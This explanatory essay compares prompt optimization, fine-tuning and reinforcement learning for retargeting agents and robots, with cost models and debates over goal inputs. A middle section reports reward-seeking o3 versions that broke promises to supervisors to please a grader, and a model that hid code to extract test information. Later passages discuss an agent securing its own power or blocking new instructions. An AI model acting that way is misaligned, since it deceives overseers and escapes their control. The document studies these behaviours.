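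Wording can also change behaviour without changing the objective. Adding 5 to a robot's reward at every step leaves its best policy the same if episodes have a fixed length, but adding irrelevant sentences to a prompt may make a model perform much worse. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) searched for trivia that would lower GPT-5 Mini's score on competition mathematics. The resulting prompt kept the original instructions but added facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. Accuracy fell from 76 to 10 percent, mostly because the model ended its responses with the placeholder from the format instruction instead of an answer. Few people would write such a prompt by accident, but the result is a reason to test even edits that look harmless.

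### What each method needs

*Supervised fine-tuning* needs messages paired with the right responses, and adjusts the weights to make those responses more probable. Reinforcement learning needs only a grader that scores whatever the model produces, as *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) sets out. GRPO, a common version, samples a group of responses to each message and gives response i the advantage

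Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. If two of eight responses earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the two successful responses get an advantage of about 1.7 and the other six get about −0.6. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that message.

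Automatic prompt optimization also needs a grader, but it can learn from written feedback as well as scores. GEPA, the optimizer that Agrawal and colleagues introduced, repeats four steps:

1. It picks a prompt from a pool, favouring prompts that have the top score on many examples.
2. It runs the agent on a small batch of tasks and collects the transcripts, the scores and any feedback, such as error messages.
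3. It gives these to a language model, which diagnoses the failures and rewrites the prompt.
4. It tests the new prompt on the same batch. If the score improves, it also tests the prompt on a validation set and adds it to the pool.

GEPA keeps a pool of prompts, including some that are best on only a few examples, because their wording may be useful later. At the end, it returns the prompt with the best average on the validation set. On four tasks, choosing which prompts to rewrite from this pool raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 when the optimizer always rewrote the current best prompt.

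A simpler method uses recordings of the agent's past work. In *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026), an ordinary coding agent reads the recordings once and writes a new prompt, for about $1.60. On four agent benchmarks, its prompts matched or beat those found by repeated search.

| Method | What the owner supplies | To change the objective again | If the base model is replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
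| Written prompt | Instructions and some test cases | Edit the text | Test the text again |
| Optimized prompt | Examples and a grader, or scored recordings | Edit the text or repeat the search | Test again, and perhaps repeat the search |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Examples with the right responses, and a model whose weights can be trained | Collect new responses and train | Train again on the same examples |
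| Reinforcement learning | Tasks, a grader, and a model whose weights can be trained | Change the grader and train | Train again with the same grader |

### Prompt optimization against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per task, and GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051.

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
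|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that need several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| Following precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| Checking claims against documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| Delegating work without revealing private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Mixed mathematics | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

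GEPA averaged six points higher with about a sixth of the attempts. The paper's headline figure of up to 35 times fewer attempts comes from the most favourable task and counts only attempts made before the best prompt was found.

The original prompts left a lot of room for improvement. One only named two input fields and asked for a third, and GEPA replaced it with a page of advice on how to search for the documents that the first search had missed. An owner who has already written careful instructions should expect a smaller gain. In *Reinforced Agent* (2026), GEPA started from a hand-written prompt for a model that reviews another agent's tool calls, and it raised accuracy from 91.0 to 92.5 percent on one part of the test and from 87.6 to 90.4 percent on another.

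Reinforcement learning had also barely begun to help on some tasks. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include GEPA's lead author, trained the same Qwen model for much longer and tested combinations of the two methods.

| Method | Predicting a program's output | Checking harder claims |
|---|---|---|
| Original model and prompt | 22.8% | 2.6% |
| GEPA | 30.2% | 10.1% |
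| Reinforcement learning | 41.4% | 19.7% |
| GEPA once, then reinforcement learning | 41.5% | 19.3% |
| GEPA and reinforcement learning in alternation | 43.7% | 22.9% |

At 256 attempts per training step, the program-prediction result took about 280,000 attempts, nearly 12 times as many as GRPO used in the earlier comparison. Each step took 163 seconds, for a total of about 50 hours. The two studies are therefore compatible. Prompt optimization gives more improvement for a few thousand attempts, while reinforcement learning can go further if the owner has a reliable grader and can run hundreds of thousands of attempts.

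Optimizing the prompt before training had no lasting benefit, because the model eventually learned the same things from training. Optimizing it after training did help, and in a separate test on the harder claims, GEPA raised the trained model's accuracy from 16.4 to 19.3 percent. Anyone who plans to do both should therefore leave the final prompt search until after training, or alternate between the two.

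The balance also depends on the skill. When Tiwari and colleagues separated the gains from alternating, they found that the new weights and the new prompt contributed about equally to the gain in checking claims, while almost all the gain in mathematics came from the weights. The base model was weak at following instructions, which put prompts at a disadvantage, but mathematics was also the only area where GRPO beat GEPA in 2025.

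Alternating between prompt revision and reinforcement learning is most useful when the model almost never succeeds at first. On an artificial path-finding task, rewards stayed near zero for about 250 steps with reinforcement learning alone, because a group of attempts that all fail provides no training signal. With prompts based on written feedback about where each path went wrong, the model began to earn rewards after about 50 steps.

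Fine-tuning can also make the next change of objective harder. Tiwari and colleagues trained one copy of the model on mathematics by reinforcement learning, then tried to train it on the harder claims. Its accuracy fell to about zero within 40 steps and stayed there for the rest of the 400 steps. A copy trained with the alternating method learned the new task almost as well as the original model did. As with a robot policy, it is safer to fine-tune a fresh copy of the original weights for each new objective.

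### Prompt optimizers on other tasks

Later tests found smaller and less reliable gains from GEPA. *Simplicity is Enough* (Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues, 2026) tested the prompts that Agrawal and colleagues had published for GPT-4.1 Mini, running each five times. On tests of following precise instructions, they improved on the original prompt by 2.4 points, about half the 4.9-point gain in the first study. AIME scores varied so much that one average over five runs had a confidence interval ten points wide. GRPO's six-point lead over GEPA on AIME could therefore be partly chance.

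Dumitrescu and colleagues work for the automation company UiPath and propose a competing optimizer, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses in GEPA. Still, their tests on five business tasks are the closest to the owner's problem. On one task, GEPA's prompt scored 10.4 points below the unoptimized one. Neither optimizer improved the routing of customer support inquiries, which is the task in the warehouse example.

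One group of researchers built an optimizer that could inspect an agent's transcripts to find out why it failed. Removing that ability made little difference on public benchmarks but considerably worsened results on specialized business tasks. The researchers suspect that the optimizing model already knew the public benchmarks from its training data. If so, gains on those benchmarks overstate what an optimizer will achieve with a company's private procedures.

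In other studies, too, the outcome depended on the task. In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 49 percent of 72 optimization runs with Claude Haiku ended with a lower score than the unoptimized prompt, but all six methods helped on one task. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) tested five models on seven benchmarks. The average score was 59.0 without optimization, 59.9 with GEPA, 61.5 with OPRO (an older method that shows a language model earlier prompts and their scores) and 63.5 with the paper's own method.

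One explanation, from *Compile as Hypothesis* (2026), is that prompt search can fix procedural problems but can't supply knowledge the model lacks. If the routing agent writes "billing" where the software expects a department code, a better prompt fixes this. If it doesn't know which team handles customs forms, it needs a list that rewording can't provide. On leading reasoning models, the paper found no statistically significant gain in accuracy from structured prompt search. The tight-budget tests fit this account. GEPA gained 3.1 points on questions that need several documents and lost 0.2 on a test of specialist knowledge.

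Varied tasks also make prompts harder to optimize, according to *p1* (2026). Suppose a new instruction raises an agent's score on complaints by 10 points and lowers its score on orders by 10. If the two are equally common, the average score doesn't change, which gives the optimizer no signal. Using separate prompts for complaints and orders would solve this.

A search can also fit its examples too closely. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line work, GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 after one set of tasks and 195 after a second. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) found that the added text consisted of named lessons about individual tasks, and that the prompt from the first set made the agent worse at later tasks. A bad starting prompt can also cause problems. When Liu, Xia and colleagues gave GEPA a defective starting prompt for school mathematics in *Reflection in the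 Dark*, accuracy fell from 23.8 to 13.5 percent.

Longer prompts also add to the cost of every message. The optimized reviewer prompt in *Reinforced Agent* had 1,599 tokens (pieces of words), up from 358. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that benchmarks AI models, lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens. At that price, the extra 1,241 tokens would cost $1,241 over 100,000 messages, or about $124 with the discount for text the provider has cached. The search for a better prompt may cost only a few dollars.

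The owner should therefore keep the old prompt as a candidate and compare the two on messages the optimizer did not use. With 200 messages for each prompt and a success rate near 80 percent, the two rates typically differ by 4 points by chance, so a gain of 3 points is weak evidence that the new prompt is better. Running both prompts on the same messages makes the comparison more precise.

### When the base model changes

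Providers replace their models every few months, so an agent's prompt or training often has to outlast the model it was made for. Agrawal and colleagues optimized prompts on Qwen3 8B and used them unchanged with GPT-4.1 Mini. The average score rose by 9.0 points, about three quarters of the 12.2-point gain from prompts optimized on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026), however, finds that optimized prompts often fail to transfer to other models or tasks.

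Even within one model, a prompt optimized before the weights change can still help afterward, but it may no longer be the best one. Tiwari and colleagues tested the model from their alternating method on the harder claims with three prompts. It scored 11.6 percent with the original prompt, 17.9 percent with one optimized for the untrained model, and 21.2 percent with its own.

Fine-tuned weights usually can't be transferred to a new model. The owner can reuse the examples and the grader but has to pay for the training again. Until then, the fine-tuned agent misses any improvement in newer models. When GPT-6 Astra succeeded GPT-5.6 Sol in September 2026, the score on a benchmark of business workflows rose from 60 to 69 percent in Artificial Analysis's tests. A company that used prompts could have had that improvement by switching models and retesting its prompts.

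A newer model can be worse at some tasks than the one it replaces. On a benchmark of professional work across 44 occupations, GPT-6 Astra rated about 45 Elo points below its predecessor, which on the usual Elo scale means evaluators would prefer the older model's work about 56 percent of the time. The new model took 24 turns per task instead of 45, so it may have stopped too early. An owner could prompt the new model for more thorough work, but should keep the old one available while testing.

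### General models on unfamiliar tasks

Leading general models can now handle some kinds of tasks their users never trained them for. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a test with turn-based games that have no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels.

Controlling a body is harder. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* had language models control a simulated Unitree G1, the same robot that BFM-Zero controls. Each model received a short written goal for each of ten tasks and practised for five episodes per task, keeping only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. Its weights never changed, but because it had practised, the test measures more than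 its first response to a prompt.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 40 episodes of navigation, playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting parts on a conveyor, but 21 of the 60 episodes of the other six tasks. The other models also completed every navigation episode. In 90 attempts, the models together put five dishes in the dishwasher rack, and none finished loading the laundry.

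Whether general models outperform specialized robot policies depends on the skill. In October 2026, 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reported a simulated contest between four general models and policies built for robots. The general models were far better at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to Paimon, a specialized policy, at manipulation such as opening doors and pouring.

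A more specific prompt sometimes corrected a model's mistakes. One model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it badly, then lifted it properly once the instructions mentioned the handles. Giving the models a record of what they had already tried also helped. The system put blocks into a box in all four layouts tested when it had that record, but in only two when it didn't. In the other two, it repeated the same failed movement with the block in its grip.

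Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines results from many robot benchmarks and ranks language models first and second, ahead of every dedicated robot policy. Playground sells evaluations, but it also reports high costs for the leading models. On the hardest tasks of one real-robot benchmark, the best language model fully completed one in ten. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and cost about $115.

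Fine-tuning may partly explain these results. Playground predicted each model's robot rating from its coding scores, and GPT-6.2 Astra's actual rating was 382 points higher than predicted. On Playground's scale, that difference multiplies the odds of outscoring a rival by about nine. Playground believes developers have begun to fine-tune their general models for robots. If so, a user who only writes a prompt would be relying on task training the developer has already done.

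An owner can also combine a language model with a trained controller. In tests from July 2026, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but completed real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. The owner can then set the overall goal in a sentence, while the controller handles balance and movement.

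### Whether the prompt sets the objective

A model can interpret a prompt correctly and still pursue a different objective that training has reinforced. Reinforcement learning makes behaviour that the grader scores highly more common, so a model may come to aim for high scores instead of what the user requested. Both aims produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the user asks for.

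Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate them in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that included no safety training and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos, in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained the other on documents with the two preferences reversed. Both copies then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

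| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

If the models had followed the leadership's wishes, the second column of percentages would be higher. The gap also widened with training. Documents favouring completion doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and multiplied them by almost 70 late in training. Across 14 sets of coding tests, the later versions also more often chose the programming style the grader supposedly preferred over what users or developers supposedly wanted.

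The researchers taught these preferences through training because a model might recognize a preference stated in a prompt as a test. They also give examples of models not following ordinary prompts. In one hand-picked transcript, the user asked for an odd number while a block of technical data showed that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model deliberately disregarded the request. In a wider set of tests designed to reveal such behaviour, two versions of o3 took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent of transcripts.

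These rates don't apply directly to released models, since the versions tested had no safety training and Højmark and colleagues note that the tendency varies with the setting. But released models show it too. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by the testing organization METR, which recorded the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model on its standard agent setup. The model hid code in its submissions to extract information about the tests it would face.

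This affects the choice between prompting and reinforcement learning. Suppose an owner trains the routing agent with a grader that rewards fast replies, then edits the prompt to put thorough answers first. The agent may still favour speed, just as a fine-tuned robot may not respond properly to a new task vector. Nobody has measured how often this happens in business agents, but the o3 results are a reason to test a fine-tuned agent with more than one objective before relying on its prompt.

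A simple test is to run the same 200 messages under two opposite instructions, such as "offer a refund first" and "offer a replacement first". If switching from the first instruction to the second lowers refunds only from 70 to 65 percent, the prompt has little effect on that decision. The owner can repeat the test after adding a note to the agent's files that a scoring program gives refunds higher scores. A capable model may recognize this as a test, so the owner also needs to check its decisions in ordinary work. The owner can enforce strict limits outside the agent, for example by having the payment software block refunds above €50.

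## When reuse pays, and whether it keeps goal inputs separate

The owner of a robot or a routing agent chooses between retargeting it and training for one objective at a time. The developer has to choose earlier, before anyone knows how many objectives there will be, and that choice determines whether the agent has a goal input.

### A cost model that includes the value of the task

The earlier break-even formula treated the loss from retargeting as a fixed sum per task. The loss usually grows with what the task is worth, so a better model makes it a share of the task's value:

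- P is the one-off cost of pretraining the agent.
- T is the cost of task-specific training for one task.
- I is the cost of retargeting the agent once.
- V is the value of a task when a specialist does it.
- L is the share of that value that the retargeted agent loses.

Over n tasks, specialists bring in n(V − T), while the retargeted agent brings in n(V − LV − I) − P. Reuse is ahead when

n > P / (T − I − LV).

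If the denominator is zero or negative, reuse never pays, because no task contributes anything towards the cost of pretraining.

Suppose that, in thousands of euros, P = 1,000, T = 30 and I = 0.1. The larger humanoid model earned 72 percent of TD3's return, so L is 0.28 if value is proportional to return. On a task worth 50, the retargeted agent loses 14 in value but saves 29.9 in costs, a net gain of 15.9, so reuse pays off after about 63 such tasks. On a task worth 200, it loses 56, so reuse never pays off. Reuse can pay off only when V is below (T − I)/L, or about 107.

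The formula overstates the benefit of reuse on low-value tasks. Nobody would spend 30 on training for a task worth 20, so the real alternative is to leave the task undone. Compared with that, reuse gains 14.3 per task and breaks even after 70 tasks, rather than the 42 that the formula gives.

| Value of each task | Best alternative to reuse | Gain per task from reuse | Tasks before reuse pays |
|---|---|---|---|
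| 10 | Leave it undone | 7.1 | 141 |
| 20 | Leave it undone | 14.3 | 70 |
| 30 | Either | 21.5 | 47 |
| 50 | Train a specialist | 15.9 | 63 |
| 100 | Train a specialist | 1.9 | 527 |
| 200 | Train a specialist | −26.1 | Never |

Reuse pays soonest on tasks worth about as much as their training would cost.

Whether reuse breaks even depends heavily on L, which varies a lot between tasks. At L = 0.1, reuse breaks even after about 101 tasks, even when each is worth 200. On OGBench's button puzzle, the best zero-shot agent succeeded 22 percent of the time and a specialist succeeded almost always, so L is about 0.78, and reuse never breaks even when each task is worth 50.

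An owner can also fine-tune a copy of the pretrained agent. If fine-tuning takes 2.25 times less training than starting from scratch, as in the drawer and quadruped experiments, it costs 13.3 per task and loses no value. It then beats retargeting on any task worth more than about 47 and recovers the cost of pretraining after 60 tasks. The 2.25 figure comes from only two simulated tasks, so the threshold is rough. But a developer may profit from pretraining mainly because it gives a good starting point for training, and the goal input may be only a minor convenience.

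A developer who sells the agent can spread P over all its buyers. The 63 tasks could be 63 customers with one task each.

### Speed and short-lived objectives

So far the specialist starts work immediately. If training takes D days and the objective lasts W days, the specialist misses a share D/W of the value. For D no greater than W, the condition becomes

n > P / (T − I − LV + V × D/W).

Suppose the warehouse's robots earn 10 a day, so an objective that lasts 20 days is worth 200, and training a specialist takes seven days. The specialist works for the remaining 13 days and earns 130, or 100 after the training cost of 30. The retargeted robots work all 20 days at 72 percent of the specialist's rate and earn 143.9. Reuse now pays after 23 tasks, although it would never pay if the specialist were ready at once. Even if training were free, the retargeted robots would earn more whenever the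 share of the objective's duration spent on training (D/W) exceeded the share of earnings lost through reuse (L), which here means any objective that lasts less than 25 days.

The owner can also use both, running the retargeted robots for the first seven days and the specialist for the other 13, which brings in 150.3. The switch is worthwhile because the retargeted robots would earn 36.4 less than the specialist over those 13 days, slightly more than the 30 that training costs.

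If the objective changes every five days, a specialist that takes seven days to train is never ready in time. But the owner could keep running a specialist trained for an earlier objective. If that specialist earns 60 percent of the value under the new objective, retargeting gains only 5.9 more per task and takes 170 tasks, or more than two years, to break even. Frequent changes therefore favour retargeting only if the objectives really conflict. For example, a robot that already saves battery may do almost as well when the owner wants less wear on the motors.

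Retargeting also helps an owner who doesn't know how long an objective will last. The owner can retarget now and train later if the objective lasts, which avoids wasting money on training for one that the customer drops after a week.

### The argument from commercial demand

If many tasks are short-lived or of modest value, the cost model suggests a hopeful argument about oversight:

1. Buyers want agents that can pursue many objectives, and they change those objectives often.
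2. Retargeting one trained agent serves these objectives more cheaply than training an agent for each.
3. Developers therefore keep the objective in a separate goal input.
4. People can read and edit such an input.
5. Competition therefore favours designs whose objectives people can inspect.

Yann LeCun comes closest to defending the whole chain. His lecture *World Models* (2026) defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish new tasks with little or no training. It advises researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of planning, except to correct the system when a plan doesn't turn out as predicted. LeCun is executive chairman of AMI Labs, a start-up that wants to become the main provider of intelligent systems in industries from logistics to healthcare.

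LeCun calls the proposed design *objective-driven*. It is a form of model-predictive control, which picks the sequence of actions whose predicted states, s₁ to s_K, have the lowest total cost:

C_task(s_K) + Σₜ C_guard(sₜ).

The task cost measures how far the last state is from the goal. The *guardrail* costs penalize unsafe states along the way. Suppose the task cost is the robot's final distance from the dock in metres, and the guardrail adds 3 for each step on the pedestrian crossing. One plan reaches the dock with a single step on the crossing, for a total cost of 3. Another avoids the crossing but ends 10 metres short, for a total of 10, so the robot chooses the first plan. If the owner raises the guardrail to 20 per step, the robot chooses the second plan, with no retraining. Both costs are written down where a person can read them.

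In VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world*, LeCun says that such systems take their objectives from users and that "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals". In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he contrasts these systems with language models, which he says developers make safe by fine-tuning rather than by design. AMI Labs presents controllability as a selling point for factories, robots and hospitals.

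Herd (2024) offers a different defence of the third step in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, which predicts that the first developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI) will probably build it to follow instructions instead of giving it human values to pursue. The developers then don't have to solve ethics before they launch, and they stay in charge and can change course as they learn. Herd's model is a good employee who, when told to raise sales of one product, doesn't do it by ruining sales of another, and who checks before making large commitments. Developers also have a commercial reason to choose this design, because customers pay for an agent that does what they ask, and few would rent one that pursued somebody else's idea of the good.

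### Evidence that buyers want many objectives

The best evidence comes from office software. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) reports that weekly users of Custom GPTs and Projects, which let people save instructions and files for recurring work, rose 19-fold during the year. About 20 percent of Enterprise customers' messages went through these tools. The bank BBVA regularly uses more than 4,000 Custom GPTs. Training a specialist for each, at 30,000 euros apiece as in the earlier example, would cost more than 120 million euros.

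OpenAI sells these features and doesn't give the number of users at the start of the year for this comparison. A saved folder of files also isn't always a new objective. Still, 4,000 assistants at one bank are hard to explain without demand for many small tasks defined in text. Broader spending figures are less informative. The investment firm Menlo Ventures (2025) estimates that companies spent $37 billion on generative AI in 2025, up from $11.5 billion in 2024, but that total doesn't separate prompted agents from specialized ones.

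For robots and other physical systems, the evidence is mostly about investors. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in its seed round and its competitor World Labs raised $1 billion, according to VentureBeat. In September 2026, Begeek's *World models* (2026) described the commercial uses of such companies' technology as unclear and noted that even some of their partners and suppliers don't know exactly what they are building. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report, quotes AMI Labs' Michael Rabbat as saying the company is in a "research and building phase". Both articles suggest that the companies are keeping quiet to hold off competitors, so their silence isn't evidence that nobody wants the product. But outsiders can't yet tell whether customers will pay for objective-driven systems. The Mercedes-Benz pilot is a small piece of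 evidence that they won't, because its developers gave a general robot model weeks of further training for the job.

### OpenAI's withdrawal from self-serve fine-tuning

If retargeting is cheaper, customers should be moving away from fine-tuning. OpenAI, a large supplier, is moving away from it, and in a notice dated May 7, 2026, it restricted the service that lets customers fine-tune its models themselves. According to Tessl, a software company, OpenAI first stopped new organizations from creating fine-tuning jobs, then cut off those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days, and will stop everyone else from creating new jobs on January 6, 2027. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the base model, according to an email quoted in the forum post *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability* (2026).

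Only a year earlier, OpenAI had compared a standard GPT model to a store-bought suit and a fine-tuned one to a tailored suit. Tessl attributes the change to better general models, which need less fine-tuning. This fits the prompt-optimization studies, where a better prompt often gave much of the gain that a modest amount of training did.

Customers may instead have stayed away because they couldn't tune the newest models. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* (2026), a developer pointed out that customers could apply supervised fine-tuning only to versions of GPT-4.1, and reinforcement learning only to o4-mini, which was due to shut down later that year.

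The closure of a service is also weak evidence about the technique. OpenAI's *Deprecations* also lists November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for its stored prompts and evaluation platform, which doesn't show that customers have stopped writing prompts. People who want to fine-tune can still use open-weight models.

The closure pushes OpenAI's customers towards goal inputs, because editing the prompt is now the main way most of them can change an objective. OpenAI also tells customers to move their stored prompts into their own application code, where they can review each change and keep old versions, as they do with the rest of their software.

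### Where developers can do without an explicit objective

A text prompt is a goal input, so this market evidence supports the claim that developers will keep a goal input, but not that they will keep a reward or cost function. Prompts meet the demand for changeable objectives, while the model's weights determine what the words mean in practice. LeCun regards this as a defect, and Brown University (2026) reports his view that an agent that can't predict the consequences of its actions may be dangerous. But the 4,000 assistants at BBVA are evidence that buyers will accept such agents, at least for office work.

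High-volume tasks are a second gap. If a robot sorts the same parcels for five years and the work is worth 10 a day, the total is 18,250, and a 28 percent loss comes to 5,110. Training a specialist costs 30, so most of the work could go to specialists even if most objectives are short-lived. A specialist doesn't need a goal input, and including one means training behaviours that nobody will use. A fine-tuned copy is a mixed case, because it still has the input but may no longer respond to it.

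### Wentworth and Shah on retargeting a learned search

Developers might not have to build a goal input if training produces one. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) proposes a way to use such an input. The proposal assumes that a capable AI will develop a general-purpose search process, which can take many goals and return a plan for each, and that some of the AI's internal concepts will match human ones. Researchers with good enough tools for reading neural networks could then find the search process and the concept they want the AI to pursue, and connect the two. Wentworth argues that this would remove the problem of an AI learning a different goal from the intended one, though someone would still have to choose the right goal.

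Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, doubted that the search process would exist. Shah considered its existence a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with little evidence behind it. Searching also takes more computation than using heuristics, which are shortcuts for finding good options. A model can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans if it can do only 10¹⁵ operations. It might compare ten or a million plans, but then most of the intelligence lies in whatever proposed them, and changing the goal used to compare them might have little effect.

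Wentworth replied that search need not mean trying everything, and gave the example of A*, a standard route-finding algorithm. A* first explores the routes with the lowest total of distance so far and estimated distance to the goal. If the dock is 20 squares straight ahead on an open floor divided into squares, A* with a good estimate examines about 20 squares. With no estimate, it examines nearly every square within 20 steps, or about 800.

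Shah answered that this made matters worse, because one would have to replace both the goal and the estimate. Shah said such estimates are extremely specific to the setting and the goal, and expected the estimates to become more specialized as systems became more powerful.

Wentworth replied that a program can generate heuristics automatically by *relaxing* the problem, which means dropping some of its constraints. If a robot ignores the walls in a maze, the shortest route is a straight line, and the length of that line is a useful estimate of the real route's length. Wentworth also replied that such heuristics tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal, since straight-line distance helps with any pair of start and end points.

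In the warehouse, relaxation helps with some new goals more than others. If the goal moves from bay 14 to bay 3, the robot only has to measure the distance to a different point. If the owner wants to save battery, relaxation still works, because the robot can estimate the charge it would need to drive in a straight line with no load. If the owner wants as little noise as possible, the relaxed problem may have a solution that makes no noise. The estimate would then be zero everywhere, and the robot would be back to searching 800 squares.

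Shah then distinguished an AI that calls a search routine as a tool, with other parts deciding what to search for, from an AI that is entirely a search for one fixed goal. Shah saw no reason why training would keep the heuristics general in the second kind. Wentworth had the first kind in mind and pointed to people, who can take on jobs as different as finding housing for 13 guests and moderating an online debate. Shah didn't expect that anyone could easily retarget an adult human, even with full access to the brain. Wentworth thought retargeting would basically work, but that the result would be quite unlike a normal person, because most people spend most of their time acting on stored habits.

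Shah finally asked why training wouldn't fix the search on reward, if fixing it on one goal does no harm. Wentworth answered that a search routine is useful partly because it can call itself on smaller problems, such as getting to the corridor before getting to the dock, so it has to keep accepting new goals. Only the outermost call, the one for the overall objective, would need retargeting. Shah found this design plausible and agreed that the efficiency objection didn't clearly apply to it. But Shah still expected real systems to rely more on what they had learned for their training domains and less on search.

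Another commenter illustrated the point about heuristics with Stockfish, a chess program. Its search could take any goal, but its speed comes from judging which moves are likely to win. Those judgments and its tables of solved endgames would be useless if the goal were to maximize the number of pawns it ever has. Finding equally good heuristics for pawns would probably take a separate learning process, so a retargeted AI would lose to specialized ones. Wentworth's defenders replied that the most dangerous systems will be general ones, which have to handle unfamiliar tasks anyway, and that a retargeted AI might pursue its new goal inefficiently but well enough. The commenter still expected a large gap in performance, because a general system can be much better at some goals than at others.

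The experiments with retargetable agents provide quantitative evidence on this disagreement. A value function trained for one reward is a heuristic of the kind Shah described, and planners can no longer use it when the reward changes. A successor measure is closer to Wentworth's kind, because it doesn't depend on the reward. The loss from that generality is L, which was 28 percent on the humanoid's rewards and about 78 percent on the button puzzle. General heuristics therefore exist, but on some tasks they are far worse than specialized ones. The designers made these agents retargetable on purpose, so the results don't show that ordinary training would produce a search process that anyone could find and redirect.

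### Goal inputs and trained habits

LeCun's "by construction" applies to the search, which minimizes the costs it receives but still depends on learned parts. If the world model fails to predict that a pedestrian will step out, the guardrail for pedestrians adds no cost. If a network that learned from recordings of fast deliveries proposes the plans, a new cost for noise only selects the quietest of several fast routes. Shah's point about where plans come from therefore applies even when the goal is visible. A large enough gain on the task can also outweigh a guardrail that is merely a cost, as at the crossing. A hard constraint would prevent that if the predictions are right.

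Part of the objective may also be impossible to change. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023) examines the 2022 paper in which LeCun first set out the design. That version has an *intrinsic cost*, similar to pain or hunger, and a trainable *critic* that predicts this cost for future situations. People could read the intrinsic cost, but neither they nor learning could change it once the agent was running.

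Byrnes argues that such built-in drives could work against control. An agent that dislikes a low battery and reasons that people might not recharge it has a motive to secure its own power supply. LeCun also suggested rewarding the agent for joy in nearby humans. Byrnes objects that a network would have to recognize joy and the critic would have to predict it in situations unlike any in training. The agent's search would tend to find cases where either one is wrong. For example, it might find that a film with strange textures scores higher than any happy person.

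This argument concerns a design sketch, not an experiment. The 2026 lecture describes task and guardrail costs but doesn't mention hunger or pain, so the objection about built-in drives may not apply to what AMI Labs sells. The objection about the critic is harder to dismiss, because the lecture still includes a critic and planners are known to exploit errors in learned models.

Agents without a planner have less protection from old habits. The o3 versions that broke promises when they believed the grader rewarded it did so even though their prompt was perfectly readable. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd (2025) still calls instruction-following the main target in practice and thinks it is even more likely to remain so, but now expects it to be harder to achieve than the earlier post assumed. Herd had already warned in that post that an agent that took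 "follow instructions" to an extreme might prevent its owner from giving new instructions so that it could finish the old ones.

### Editing without reading

Goal inputs differ in how much a person can learn from looking at them.

| Goal input | What a person can edit | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|
| Reward or cost function | Any term or weight | The objective, though not the behaviour it will lead to |
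| Goal image | The desired end state | The end state, but nothing about the route |
| Text prompt | Any sentence | The request, but not how the model will interpret it |
| Task vector | All the numbers, usually by computing a new vector | Nothing directly |

The task vector is the clearest example of an input that is easy to replace but can't be interpreted, because its individual numbers have no fixed meaning. Rotating F, B and z together changes all the numbers in z but leaves every predicted return the same. The seventeenth number might relate to speed after one training run and to nothing in particular after another, so a vector saved from one model is useless in the next. Checking the fitted reward on stored states helps, but it reveals only problems that appear in the states chosen.

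Many systems convert a readable input into an unreadable one. RLZero, for example, turns a sentence into a task vector. The full version generates a video that users can check, but users of the faster version can read only their own request.

### What competition rewards

Buyers benefit directly when an agent's objective is cheap to edit, because they can use one agent for many jobs. They also need a way to write the objective, so part of the input will probably stay in a form that people understand. Buyers will pay for inspection beyond that only if it saves them more than it costs.

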